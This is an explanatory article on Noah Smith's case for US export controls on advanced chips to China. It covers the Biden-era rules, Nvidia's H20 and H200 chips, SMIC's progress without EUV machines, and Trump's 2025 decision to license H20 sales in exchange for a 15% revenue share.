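# Noah Smith's case for chip export controls and against Nvidia's AI chip sales to China

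## Who is Noah Smith, and what do the chip controls restrict?

Noah Smith is an American economist and commentator who has defended US limits on China's access to advanced computer chips since President Joe Biden's administration announced the first broad set of them in October 2022. His influence comes through Noahpinion, a newsletter that is mostly about economics but often covers technology and geopolitics. As Smith recounts in *So, what is Noahpinion anyway?*, he studied physics, went to the University of Michigan for a doctorate in economics, taught finance at Stony Brook University and then wrote a column for Bloomberg Opinion. He started the newsletter on the side near the end of 2020 and went full time in late 2021. By his count in *Why I left Bloomberg* (2025), it had only 70 paid subscribers in its first week. Sidestack, a newsletter directory, lists more than 450,000 free and 10,000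 paid subscribers in its *Noahpinion* entry. Smith wrote in April 2026 in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* that he is "not an AI researcher," and for that reason he declined to judge a claim by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, that China could link up many older chips to do the work of newer ones.

### Chips and the machines that make them

An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of a product abroad or requires a licence for it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the chip controls, which Smith divides into two types. Controls on AI chips cover finished processors, such as Nvidia's, that do the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Controls on chipmaking equipment cover the machines used to make chips, especially the lithography machines that print circuit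 patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The dispute in Washington is over AI chips; Smith wrote in 2026 that almost nobody there argues for selling EUV machines to China.

Suppose a Chinese internet company wants to buy 10,000 AI chips for a new data centre from Nvidia, which designs its chips in California and has them manufactured by TSMC in Taiwan. Controls on AI chips block that purchase. The company can then turn to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and Washington has no direct way to forbid one Chinese company from selling to another. But US rules bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, so Huawei has to use SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC in turn needs machines from ASML and from American and Japanese suppliers. Controls on equipment restrict sales of those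 machines, which limits the chips China can make itself.

The effect on manufacturing shows in the "node", the industry's label in nanometres for each generation of manufacturing process (a smaller number means a more advanced one). *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper in which Chris McGuire argues for keeping the controls, puts SMIC at 7 nanometres. Nvidia last used that node for an AI chip released in 2020, and its current chips use 4. The paper also reports that, despite the controls, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of AI chip silicon for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

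### Training, inference and compute

Compute is the total processing capacity available for training and running AI models. Multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each gives an estimate. A country can therefore run short of compute because its chips are too slow, too few, or both.

Training builds a model from data by setting a very large set of numbers, called weights. The chips run examples through the model, measure the error in each output, and adjust the weights to reduce it. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. During inference the weights stay fixed, and the chip produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

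In training, all the data is available at the start, so the chip can work through large blocks of it in parallel, and speed is usually limited by how many calculations the chip can do per second. In inference, each new token depends on the tokens before it. To produce the next one, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again, along with a store of intermediate results about the conversation so far (the key-value cache), which grows with every token. This involves a lot of fetching and little arithmetic, so the usual limit is memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move from its memory to its processor each second. Venkat Somala writes in *Ban the H20*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that chips typically use 30–50% of their calculating capacity in training but only about 10% when generating tokens.

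Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training bigger ones on more data, so policymakers could treat inference as a minor concern. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, describes how new "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 gave better answers when they used more compute to work through a problem before replying. Developers also began to use inference to generate training data. As a result, a chip good only at inference became useful for building better models as well as for serving customers.

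### The rules from 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The official summary, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), says the controls aim to restrict China's ability to "both purchase and manufacture" certain high-end chips. It gives weapons development, military decision-making and human rights abuses as the reasons.

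*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, sets out the two-part test for AI chips. The control covered any chip that could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The exchange speed, called interconnect bandwidth, matters because AI data centres link thousands of chips together. The cut-off was Nvidia's A100, the company's top chip of 2020. The rule only required sellers to get a licence, but officials told them to expect a refusal, so in practice it was a ban.

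For equipment, BIS drew the line by what a Chinese factory produces:

- logic chips (processors) at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, if they use the newer non-planar transistor designs;
- DRAM, the short-term memory in computers, at 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

A Chinese-owned factory above any of these thresholds could expect to be refused a licence, while BIS would decide case by case for factories owned by multinationals. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories develop or produce chips. Washington also applied its "foreign direct product rule", which extends US law to goods made abroad with American technology, so a manufacturer in Taiwan or South Korea could not simply make the restricted AI chips instead.

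CSIS explains why the US had to restrict chip sales to China and China's means of designing and making chips at the same time. In September 2022 the public knew only that Washington had told Nvidia and its rival AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China. Critics objected that this would help Chinese chip designers catch up by giving them the customers they had always lacked. CSIS agreed that this was a problem with a ban on chip sales alone, but replied that the October rules also cut Chinese designers off from the software, factories and machines they would need to serve those customers.

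The control covered an AI chip only if it reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could comply by lowering the interconnect speed and keeping the processing power. The result was the H800, which Gregory Allen of CSIS described to a House committee as a degraded version of the H100, Nvidia's 2022 flagship, made for the Chinese market to comply with the new rules. RAND judges that the H800 nonetheless matched the H100's performance. By RAND's account, Commerce understood the mistake in the rule within a month but took until October 2023 to correct it. The Chinese company DeepSeek later said it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on H800s.

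BIS corrected this on 17 October 2023 by dropping interconnect speed from the test (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Supercomputing*, 2023). A chip was now controlled if it exceeded either the old threshold for processing power or a new one for "performance density", meaning processing power relative to chip area. The density limit stops sellers from getting round the rule with smaller chips that buyers could combine. BIS also required licences for sales to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries abroad, and extended the controls to more types of chipmaking equipment.

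Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, which stayed under both new limits by giving up most of the H100's processing power. Neither limit covered memory bandwidth. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, Heim called the redesign "the typical game", in which "new chips get created right below those lines", and said Nvidia had pushed the uncontrolled specification as high as it could.

The last big package of the Biden years followed on 2 December 2024. *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists controls on 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, along with 140 additions to the Entity List, the government's register of foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American goods. BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule so it could cover machines built abroad if they contained American-made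 chips or chips made with American technology. Machines shipped from Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls, were exempt.

The December package also covered high-bandwidth memory for the first time. This fast memory sits in stacks beside the processor in an AI chip and accounts for roughly half of the chip's manufacturing cost, according to Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel was speaking in Welch and Schneider (2024), *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, a discussion whose participants all wanted tougher rules and thought these had come late. He said that after October 2022 China's share of the big equipment makers' sales had risen from about 30% to as much as 49% at some companies, as Chinese factories bought whatever was still legal. Allen, also on the panel, thought the controls had still had some effect, because SMIC could not make as many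 7-nanometre chips as it wanted. Patel's sales figures are consistent with that, since much of what the factories bought was older types of machine or stock for later years.

### Four Nvidia chips compared

The debate over AI chip sales centers on a few Nvidia products. The H100, H200 and H20 belong to the Hopper generation, and Blackwell is the next generation.

| Chip | Processing power at FP8 (trillion operations per second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Sale to China at the end of 2024 |
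|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 295 | 96 | 4.0 | Generally allowed |
| H100 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | Barred |
| H200 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | Barred |
| Blackwell (B200) | about 5,000 | 180 | 8.0 | Barred |

FP8 is a number format that uses eight bits for each number. Arithmetic with fewer bits is faster but less exact, so a fair comparison must use the same format for every chip. The processing figures for the H100, H200 and Blackwell chips come from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours strict controls. The Blackwell figure is actually for the GB200, a close relative of the B200. The H20's processing figure is derived from RAND's estimate that its computational performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's. The memory figures come from Somala for the H20 and from SemiAnalysis' *AI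 Chips for LLM Inference* for the other chips.

The gap between two of these chips depends on whether you compare processing power or memory bandwidth. The H200 has about 6.7 times the processing power of the H20 but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but about 40% more memory bandwidth, which makes it better for inference. Blackwell has about 2.5 times the H200's processing power at FP8 and 1.7 times its memory bandwidth.

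Nvidia has advertised a far larger gap, claiming that Blackwell has 30 times the H200's inference performance. Khan and colleagues point out that this figure compares individual chips without accounting for price, and that it is based on Blackwell using a four-bit format while the H200 uses an eight-bit one. They estimate that the two chips deliver nearly the same performance per dollar on many inference tasks, while Blackwell delivers up to five times as much on the inference tasks that suit it best and about 1.5 times as much in training. Performance per dollar is arguably the better measure for policy, because a buyer can link more of the weaker chips together if it can get enough of them.

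The two bottlenecks explain the H20's unusual profile. If processing power is the only limit, a training job that takes 30 days on 1,000 H100s would take about 200 days on 1,000 H20s. Finishing in 30 days would require about 6,700 H20s, and in practice linking that many chips causes further losses.

At inference, however, the H20 can be faster than the H100. When a single user queries a trained model whose weights fill 70 gigabytes, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes for every token, so its top speed is roughly its memory bandwidth divided by 70 gigabytes. The H100, with a bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second, can generate at most about 48 tokens per second. The H20, with 4,000 gigabytes per second, can generate about 57. That is a little under 20% faster, close to the 20% inference advantage that the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports. The H20's lower processing power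 hardly matters here because most of the extra power would have stood idle.

The H20 does not keep that advantage in every kind of inference. When a chip serves many users at once, it can read the weights once for all of them, so it does more arithmetic per read and the H100's processing power matters more. Somala notes that a DeepSeek technique also makes short and medium-length tasks depend more on processing power, by shrinking the key-value cache by more than 90%. The H20 keeps its advantage best on long tasks, where the cache is large, and these include much of the work of reasoning models.

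The December 2024 rules did not restrict the H20. The Institute for Progress pointed out that BIS had controlled high-bandwidth memory sold separately, but not memory already packaged into a chip. Another rule banned supplying chips for large Chinese supercomputers, and the think tank argued that some buyers' H20 clusters probably violated it, but Nvidia kept selling the H20. SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia produced more than a million H20s in 2024, and most of them probably went to China.

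## Why does Smith want to slow China's chip industry?

Smith's main reason is military. He thinks China would win a long war against the United States because its factories can produce so much more, and that better technology is one of the few things that could make up for this. He set out the argument in December 2024, in Noahpinion's *How we'll know if Trump is going to sell America out*, a post that also proposed the controls as a test of Trump's China policy. As premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

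1. China can make far more weapons than the United States, and tariffs and industrial policy probably can't change that.
2. A country with fewer weapons needs better ones.
3. Better weapons, from missiles to drones, need better chips.
4. Export controls keep China's chips behind America's.
5. So the United States should keep the controls.

Smith told the podcast host Nathan Labenz in early 2025, in Cognitive Revolution's *US-China Relations*, that nuclear weapons don't remove the need for this edge. A government will use them only if it faces destruction anyway, so it can't credibly threaten to use them over a piece of an ally's territory. It needs ordinary forces for that. The United States has long relied on precision weapons, which hit a target instead of landing near it. By Smith's account, the shock wave from an explosion weakens with the cube of the distance. By that rule, the shock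 wave from a missile that lands 10 metres from a tank is 1,000 times as strong when it reaches the tank as one from a missile that lands 100 metres away.

Chips matter most for drones. An operator usually steers a drone by radio, which the enemy can jam. A drone with computer vision can find its target without a signal, but only if it has a good enough chip on board. Smith expects swarms of these drones to fight each other, which would give the side with better chips an advantage.

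This reasoning supports controls on equipment better than controls on AI chips. A drone carries a small processor, not a data-centre AI chip. Smith told Labenz that he had been thinking of computer vision, which he called "a very different kind of AI" from large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. Limits on chipmaking equipment could hold back the processors China puts in its drones. A ban on H100 sales to China would do much less, unless the models China trained on those chips had military uses.

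### AI as a deterrent

By January 2026 Smith had made those models part of his case, arguing in Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working* that America's lead in AI helps deter China from attacking Taiwan or Japan. China can outproduce the United States, so it would lose mainly if American technology decided a short, limited war. Smith thinks that if China were defeated, Xi Jinping would lose power and quite possibly his life. As long as the United States is clearly ahead in AI, China's leaders have to consider that the United States might somehow defeat their attack, which gives them another reason to wait.

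Smith thinks a delay of even five or ten years would be worth a lot. During that time, a less aggressive leader could replace Xi, China's ageing population might become less willing to go to war, and India could grow strong enough to balance China in Asia. He told Labenz much the same a year earlier, calling the next ten years the period of greatest danger. He compared China with the Soviet Union, which he said became much less aggressive after Stalin died.

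But Smith admits that he doesn't know what LLMs would do in a war. In a January 2026 post, he suggested that they might coordinate drone swarms or carry out large-scale hacking, but said this was "not clear". He had earlier told Labenz that trying to stay ahead in LLMs was "probably not gonna work", and that he didn't see DeepSeek's model as a threat. He didn't explain in the January post why he had changed his mind.

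Deterrence can work without a known military use, because it depends on what China's leaders fear. That makes deterrence hard to test. If China doesn't attack Taiwan, the reason could be America's lead in AI, its submarines, or something else.

### Engineers and machines before chips

When Biden announced the first broad controls in October 2022, Smith thought the limits on chip sales were the less important part. In Noahpinion's *Biden declares economic war on the Chinese semiconductor industry*, he argued that China most needed skilled engineers and advanced equipment from abroad. Most of the know-how is in engineers' heads, so a spy can't just steal it. South Korean companies had once learned to make cars and electronics by hiring retired Japanese engineers, and China was now recruiting chip engineers from Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

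Smith expected the new limits on Americans doing this work to be a substantial blow, though he noted that Taiwanese and South Korean engineers could still go to China. He thought equipment would be easier to control, since it's easier to make a foreign company comply than to stop individuals from taking jobs there.

Smith still ranked the controls this way in early 2025. He told Labenz that if he had been in charge, he "would have kept selling them all possible chips" and controlled only things like machinery, tools and software, where the United States had a real choke point. He predicted that the ban on chip sales would fail, but less than a year later he argued against selling China the H200.

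In the October 2022 post, Smith also explains why he thought Biden had acted when he did. Two months earlier, Smith had suggested export controls as a sanction to use if China attacked Taiwan, and he was surprised that Biden imposed them without threatening to first. He thought the controls were "a weapon with an expiration date". As China learned to make its own chips, losing access to foreign ones would hurt it less, and by the time it was ready to invade, the loss might barely affect it. But by acting early, the United States lost the ability to deter an invasion by threatening those sanctions.

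### How SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV

In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, and many commentators took this as proof that the controls had failed. Smith disagreed that September in Noahpinion's *Who's afraid of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro?*, arguing that export controls can slow a country's chip industry but can't stop it. The Soviet Union copied advanced American chips during the Cold War, but it couldn't make them reliably in large batches. In an update prompted by a reader, Smith added that Huawei had probably been developing the phone and its chip before Biden's October 2022 rules took effect. If so, the phone was a test of the earlier ban on EUV machines, not of those rules.

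SMIC made the processor on older lithography machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The light marks a pattern in a coating on the silicon wafer, which the factory then etches into the wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the DUV systems that ASML may still sell to China use 193 nanometres, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*.

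An EUV machine can print the finest patterns on a 7-nanometre chip in one exposure. A DUV machine can't print lines that close together, so the factory exposes and etches one set of lines, then moves the pattern slightly and exposes another set in the gaps. SMIC may have to expose and etch a single layer four times or more.

Factories can also multiply lines after printing them. They print widely spaced lines, coat the sides with a thin film and remove the originals, which leaves two thin lines for every one they printed. Doing this twice leaves four. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) examined a newer Huawei chip for SemiAnalysis and inferred that SMIC had reduced a pattern's spacing from 128 nanometres to 32.

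DUV is more expensive than EUV for chips this fine because the factory needs more machines and more time to make the same number of chips. It also has to line up each pattern almost perfectly with the previous one, and mistakes lower the yield, the share of chips that work.

In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview, Chris McGuire made a generous and a pessimistic assumption about the yield of Huawei's AI chips, meaning the share that work. The generous case was a 30% yield when the chips are made and a 75% yield when they are packaged with memory and other parts. The pessimistic case was 10% and 50%. In the generous case, a wafer with room for 80 large AI chips would produce 24 working chips, and 18 would survive packaging. In the pessimistic case, it would produce eight, and four would survive.

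Smith didn't expect the cost to stop China, because its government could subsidize SMIC and Huawei for as long as it liked. But he expected the two companies to reach each new generation of chips late, lose customers to better foreign products, and need ever larger subsidies. He also wanted the United States to keep tightening the rules as China found ways around them.

The export controls had plenty of loopholes. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, describe two SMIC factories joined by an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. The US had blacklisted one factory, but the other could still import many advanced machines because it officially made only older types of chip. They estimate that Huawei's network of chip factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

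### Has China's chipmaking stalled?

Smith wrote in December 2024 that SMIC had reportedly put off its 5-nanometre process until at least 2026. The claim has held up well. The research firm TechInsights took apart the Kirin 9030, Huawei's flagship phone processor of late 2025. It concluded in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) that SMIC had used N+3, an improved version of its 7-nanometre process that was still well short of the 5-nanometre processes at TSMC and Samsung.

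Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3 at about 113 million transistors per square millimetre. This is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process that uses EUV, but about 18% below their figure for TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Huawei was using that 5-nanometre process in 2020, before US rules cut it off from TSMC, and six years later its Chinese supplier still can't match it. This is probably better evidence for Smith's view than anything he cited, although restrictions from before October 2022 caused part of the lag.

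Smith went too far, however, when he wrote in January 2026 that China's chipmaking technology had "actually stalled". By then Huawei was already selling phones with chips made on SMIC's N+3 process, whose basic circuit blocks take up nearly a fifth less area than those of the previous process. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process without EUV, though slowly and at a high cost. Power consumption is a bigger weakness. Ahmad and Wagner found that the low-power core in an Apple phone chip is 20% faster on integer arithmetic than the best core in Huawei's Kirin 9030, and uses 1 watt rather than 4.5.

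Huawei has since found another way to improve its chips, one that doesn't need a new manufacturing process. In September 2026 it unveiled the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026) presents as a way round the equipment controls. The chip is made of two stacked pieces of silicon with very short connections between them. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, reports that the main piece uses N+3 and the other, which holds the cache memory, uses the older N+2, though neither company has confirmed this.

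Huawei says the new design raises transistor density by about 55%, to 238 million per square millimetre. But Huawei counts the transistors in both layers against the area of one. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that by the same method, an AMD chip due in 2026 would reach 460 million, well above Huawei's target of 295 million for 2031. The research firm Bernstein makes a more useful comparison. It estimates that Huawei's phone chips are now about three years behind Apple's, down from four for the previous generation, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese news report.

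### Yields, closed companies and the EUV prototype

Smith's claims about low yields are harder to check, because most of the public evidence is rumour or inference. Patel and colleagues described SMIC's yields in 2024 as "rumored to be poor", especially for large chips. A TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested expected significant yield problems with N+3. Bernstein still listed yield among the challenges for Huawei's stacked chips in 2026.

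But Smith was wrong about how much SMIC could produce. He told Labenz that China couldn't make 7-nanometre chips "in any appreciable volume", but McGuire said later that year that Huawei was making more than 50 million smartphone chips a year. Huawei was making far fewer AI chips. McGuire cited a US government estimate that it could make only 200,000 of them in 2025, and a news report that it planned to make 600,000 in 2026. Nvidia was making about five million a year, each several times as powerful as Huawei's.

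Huawei can make many more phone chips than AI chips partly because AI chips are larger, and a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If 60% of phone chips have no defects, and defects occur at random, only about 8% of chips five times as large would have none (0.6 to the fifth power). Designers can salvage some defective chips by switching off the faulty parts. Huawei also has to divide SMIC's limited capacity between phones and AI.

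Smith's weakest evidence is his claim that more than 22,000 Chinese semiconductor companies had shut down "in the last five years". He wrote this in December 2024, when the October 2022 rules had been in force for only 26 of those 60 months. The figure also excludes new companies, so it can't show whether the industry shrank. Smith claimed only that the controls had caused some of the closures, which may well be true but isn't much evidence of how well the controls work.

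In January 2026 Smith also suggested that China's reported prototype EUV machine was another "Potemkin breakthrough". According to the news story he quoted, a team of former ASML engineers had finished the machine in early 2025. It could generate EUV light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

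Smith was right that getting from a prototype to a factory takes much more work, and he noted that China still had no clear source for the extremely smooth mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. But he wrote that it wasn't clear whether the prototype worked, although the story he was quoting called it "operational". If China makes its first EUV chips in 2030, that will be four years after Smith's post, a little less than the five to ten years of delay he hoped for, though making them in large numbers would take longer.

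### Could the controls provoke China?

Controls that hurt China enough to deter a war might also help cause one. Gregory Allen of CSIS raised this concern two weeks after the first rules came out, in The New York Times' *Biden Just Clobbered China's Chip Industry* (2022). He recalled that America's refusal to sell oil to Japan before Pearl Harbor had led the Japanese to conclude they were "functionally at war" with the United States. The chip rules were narrower than the oil embargo, but Allen doubted China would see it that way.

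The comparison is imperfect because Japan needed oil to keep its existing ships and planes running, while China can still make plenty of chips for its weapons. Labenz thought China could probably already make enough for whatever drones it wanted. To the extent that this is true, the controls provoke China less than the embargo provoked Japan, but they also do less to weaken China's military.

Labenz was more worried about Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's best chips. If China can't buy those chips, an invasion wouldn't put its own supply at risk, so it has less to lose and might even see a benefit in cutting off the United States. He also worried that American AI executives' talk of using overwhelming superiority in AI to dictate terms to China could push it to act sooner. Smith replied, "You might be right," and added that he didn't understand the technology well enough to judge.

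Smith also argued that the American export controls didn't start the rivalry, because Xi had already set out to end China's dependence on American technology through policies such as the industrial plan Made in China 2025. The controls have still boosted that effort. NPR's *In the shadow of U.S. export controls*, a December 2025 report from a chip industry fair in Shenzhen, describes them as a "rallying cry" and puts Chinese government spending on a self-reliant chip industry at more than $200 billion.

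Smith sees the Cold War as the best guide, when the United States deterred the Soviet Union for decades without fighting it directly. He wants to deter China in the same way until the danger passes, and expects the two countries to be friends again eventually. He told Labenz that "unilateral weakening of all our deterrence methods" would not restore that friendship any sooner.

This doesn't answer Labenz's point about Taiwan. Whether the controls make an attack less likely depends partly on how China's leaders expect their chip industry to develop. They have a good reason to wait if they think it will catch up in a few years, but if they think it will keep falling behind, they may decide that their chances are better now than later.

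## What did Smith say when Trump allowed H20 sales?

In December 2024, a month before Donald Trump returned to office, Smith wrote in Noahpinion that Biden's export controls on the Chinese chip industry would be a test of Trump's China policy. Keeping them would show that Trump wanted to resist China, and cancelling them would show the opposite.

Smith didn't trust tariffs as a sign of what Trump really wanted, because he thought much of Trump's tariff policy was theatre. Trump had promised a 60% tariff on Chinese goods during the campaign, but by December he was threatening China with only 10%, and Mexico and Canada with 25%. Export controls seemed a better guide to Smith because a president can cancel them without Congress and would probably face little backlash, since few voters follow them.

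In his first term, Trump lifted restrictions on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, reportedly as a personal favour to Xi Jinping, and Congress tried and failed to keep them in place. Smith thought Trump might do something similar again, perhaps in return for China dropping its export controls on drone batteries and various metals. He called those controls "far less formidable" than America's.

### The H20 from April to August 2025

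At first, Trump tightened the rules. In April 2025 his administration barred Nvidia from selling the H20 to China without a licence, although Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with Biden's limits. The Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had rushed to buy H20s to run DeepSeek's models, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. The administration sent "is-informed" letters instead of going through the usual process of writing a regulation. ChinaTalk describes these letters as a fast way to tell a company that it can no longer sell a product. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion write-off.

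The administration reversed itself in mid-July, when Nvidia and AMD announced that officials had promised to approve sales of the H20 and of AMD's MI308, another AI chip designed to stay within the export limits. But the Commerce Department held back the licences. The Tax Policy Center dates the agreement that ended the delay to 6 August, when Huang met Trump. Under the agreement, Nvidia and AMD would pay the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump confirmed Nvidia's share at a news conference a few days later. He said he had first asked for 20%, and he called the H20 "obsolete", as Fortune (2025) reported.

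By then the Chinese government was discouraging its companies from buying the chip. Soon after the July reversal, it ordered regulators to look for "loopholes and back doors" in Nvidia's chips, according to Miller's *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas*. China's internet regulator asked Nvidia whether anyone could track H20s or switch them off remotely. Brookings reports that the authorities told Chinese AI companies not to buy H20s, and that Nvidia stopped making them.

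On 27 August Nvidia reported that it had sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter that ended in July. Commerce had not yet issued the licences by then, so the figure is little evidence of Chinese demand. Nvidia had sold the chip in China in 2024, so Brookings's statement that it "never sold any H20 chips" could only be true of the months after the reversal.

### Smith's post of 16 July

Smith responded almost immediately in Noahpinion's *Trump is enabling Chinese power*. He was angry that the administration had allowed H20 sales and had also lifted restrictions on exports of chip-design software. It had imposed the software restrictions in May and dropped them within weeks, though Smith thought they closed "a major hole" in Biden's policy. He called the two reversals a "capitulation" and complained that the United States had received no obvious concession in return. China had even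 announced new export controls on battery technology at about the same time.

Smith's main guess was that Trump had backed down because of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful electric motors and many electronic parts. China dominates the mining and refining of these metals, and it had restricted exports to the United States, where even the defence industry depends on them. Smith expected that developing other sources would take a long time.

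Smith's other guess was that Nvidia had lobbied successfully. It was the world's most valuable company, and Huang had met Trump the week before the announcement. Smith wondered whether Huang had promised Trump political support, but wrote that "we'll never know". He also thought a personal appeal from a rich and powerful man might have been enough.

The rare-earth explanation has some support, since Fortune described the H20 reversal as part of a truce in the trade war. But if Smith was right about it, he was probably wrong to suggest that Trump got nothing, because Trump would have been trading chips for minerals that American factories needed. The American Action Forum, a think tank that criticized the later revenue share, thought access to rare earths might bring security benefits that offset some of the risk of selling H20s. Smith could still fairly call the deal a capitulation if China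 was only returning what it had taken away.

Smith had foreseen this kind of trade in December but had underestimated China's export controls. He had called them far less formidable than America's, but they now included what he described as "an incredibly effective way to threaten America's economy".

Most of the July post was about policies other than chip exports. Smith wrote that relaxing export controls might not even be the most important way Trump was helping China. He was worried about tariffs on allies. Chinese factories can make goods cheaply partly because they make so many of them, and Smith thought American companies could match that scale only if they could also sell freely in Europe, Japan and South Korea. Tariffs would break up this common market. He also criticized cuts to research funding, efforts to push out Chinese researchers and the closure of a White House shipbuilding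 office.

### Did the December test work?

Trump passed Smith's test in July 2025, if the test is taken literally. Smith had asked whether Trump would cancel Biden's controls, but Biden had never banned the H20. Trump banned it in April and then agreed to license it in July, which left the chip under slightly tighter rules than when he took office. Smith acknowledged in July that Trump had also kept the controls on chipmaking equipment and had even considered expanding them. Smith had long considered those controls more important than limits on chip sales.

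*Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, still calls the H20 decision "a sharp break from Biden-era controls." That's true of the reasoning behind it, since Biden's officials wanted to limit China's AI, while Trump's hoped to keep China reliant on American technology. According to ChinaTalk, many Biden officials had also wanted to restrict the H20, but they disagreed among themselves and ran out of time. Trump restricted it in April, so when he allowed sales in July, he reversed a real gain for supporters of the controls but didn't cancel anything Biden had done.

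Smith blamed indecision, incompetence, corruption and a preoccupation with culture wars at home, and didn't conclude that Trump had switched sides. He had seriously considered that possibility earlier, because parts of Trump's movement saw Russia as a friend and China was Russia's most important ally. But by July Trump had resumed military aid to Ukraine and increased weapons sales to Taiwan, and Smith wrote that the record didn't fit "the simple story of an alignment flip".

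A month later, on 18 August, Smith (2025) offered another explanation in *The U.S.-China competition is on pause*. He suggested that both countries had set their rivalry aside to deal with domestic problems. He thought Americans were tired and their leaders distracted, while China was concentrating on its economy.

The test failed partly because the controls are a large collection of rules. Trump could tighten some and loosen others, as he did with design software within a few weeks, so there was no single decision to keep or cancel them.

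It also relied on Trump being free to choose. Smith picked the controls because Trump wouldn't need Congress and wouldn't face much public pressure, but he didn't allow for pressure from China. A president who badly wanted to hold China back might still license the H20 if the alternative was a shortage of rare earths in American weapons factories. The decision alone doesn't show whether Trump is that kind of president or one who doesn't care about China, and Smith himself explained the reversal by saying Trump had given in to a threat.

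It would be more useful to judge each decision by how much it adds to China's compute. By that standard, the H20 matters less than the H200, which Biden's rules did bar and Trump said in December 2025 he would allow.

### The 15% revenue share

The payment was a share of revenue, not profit. Nvidia would owe the government $150 million for every $1 billion of H20s it sold in China. If half of that revenue were profit, the payment would equal 30% of the profit.

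The legal basis was vague. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in late August that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15% but hadn't published a regulation, as Fortune reported. The main objections to the arrangement came from people other than Smith, who doesn't appear to have commented on it. His January 2026 post on the chip controls doesn't mention it.

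One objection is that Nvidia's payment to the government is an export tax, which the US Constitution forbids. Tax Notes, a publisher of tax news, points to Article I, section 9, clause 5, which bans taxes on goods "exported from any State". Nvidia pays only if it sells the chips abroad, so the arrangement works much like an export tax even though the government doesn't call it one. The Tax Policy Center also thought such a levy appeared unconstitutional.

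But the ban probably doesn't apply, according to the legal blog Dorf on Law's *Are Government Stakes in Private Enterprises the New Tariffs?* (2025). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia isn't exporting them from any American state. This answers the constitutional objection well, but it doesn't explain what power Trump had to demand the money. NPR's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip sales to China* (2025) noted that this was unclear.

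A more serious objection is that the government was charging for a security licence. The government requires the licence because China might use the chip to harm the United States. Nvidia's 15% payment doesn't make a dangerous chip safer, and if the chip is already safe, there is no security reason to hold up the sale. The American Action Forum argued that the payment cast doubt on the security case for the restrictions.

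The sale and the payment are separate questions, as CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* points out. Someone could think the H20 was weak enough to sell and still object to the payment. A government can also reasonably accept some risk for something it needs, such as rare earths. But the money is a poor reason to take that risk. Even $10 billion of H20 sales would bring the government only $1.5 billion, less than a thousandth of annual federal spending.

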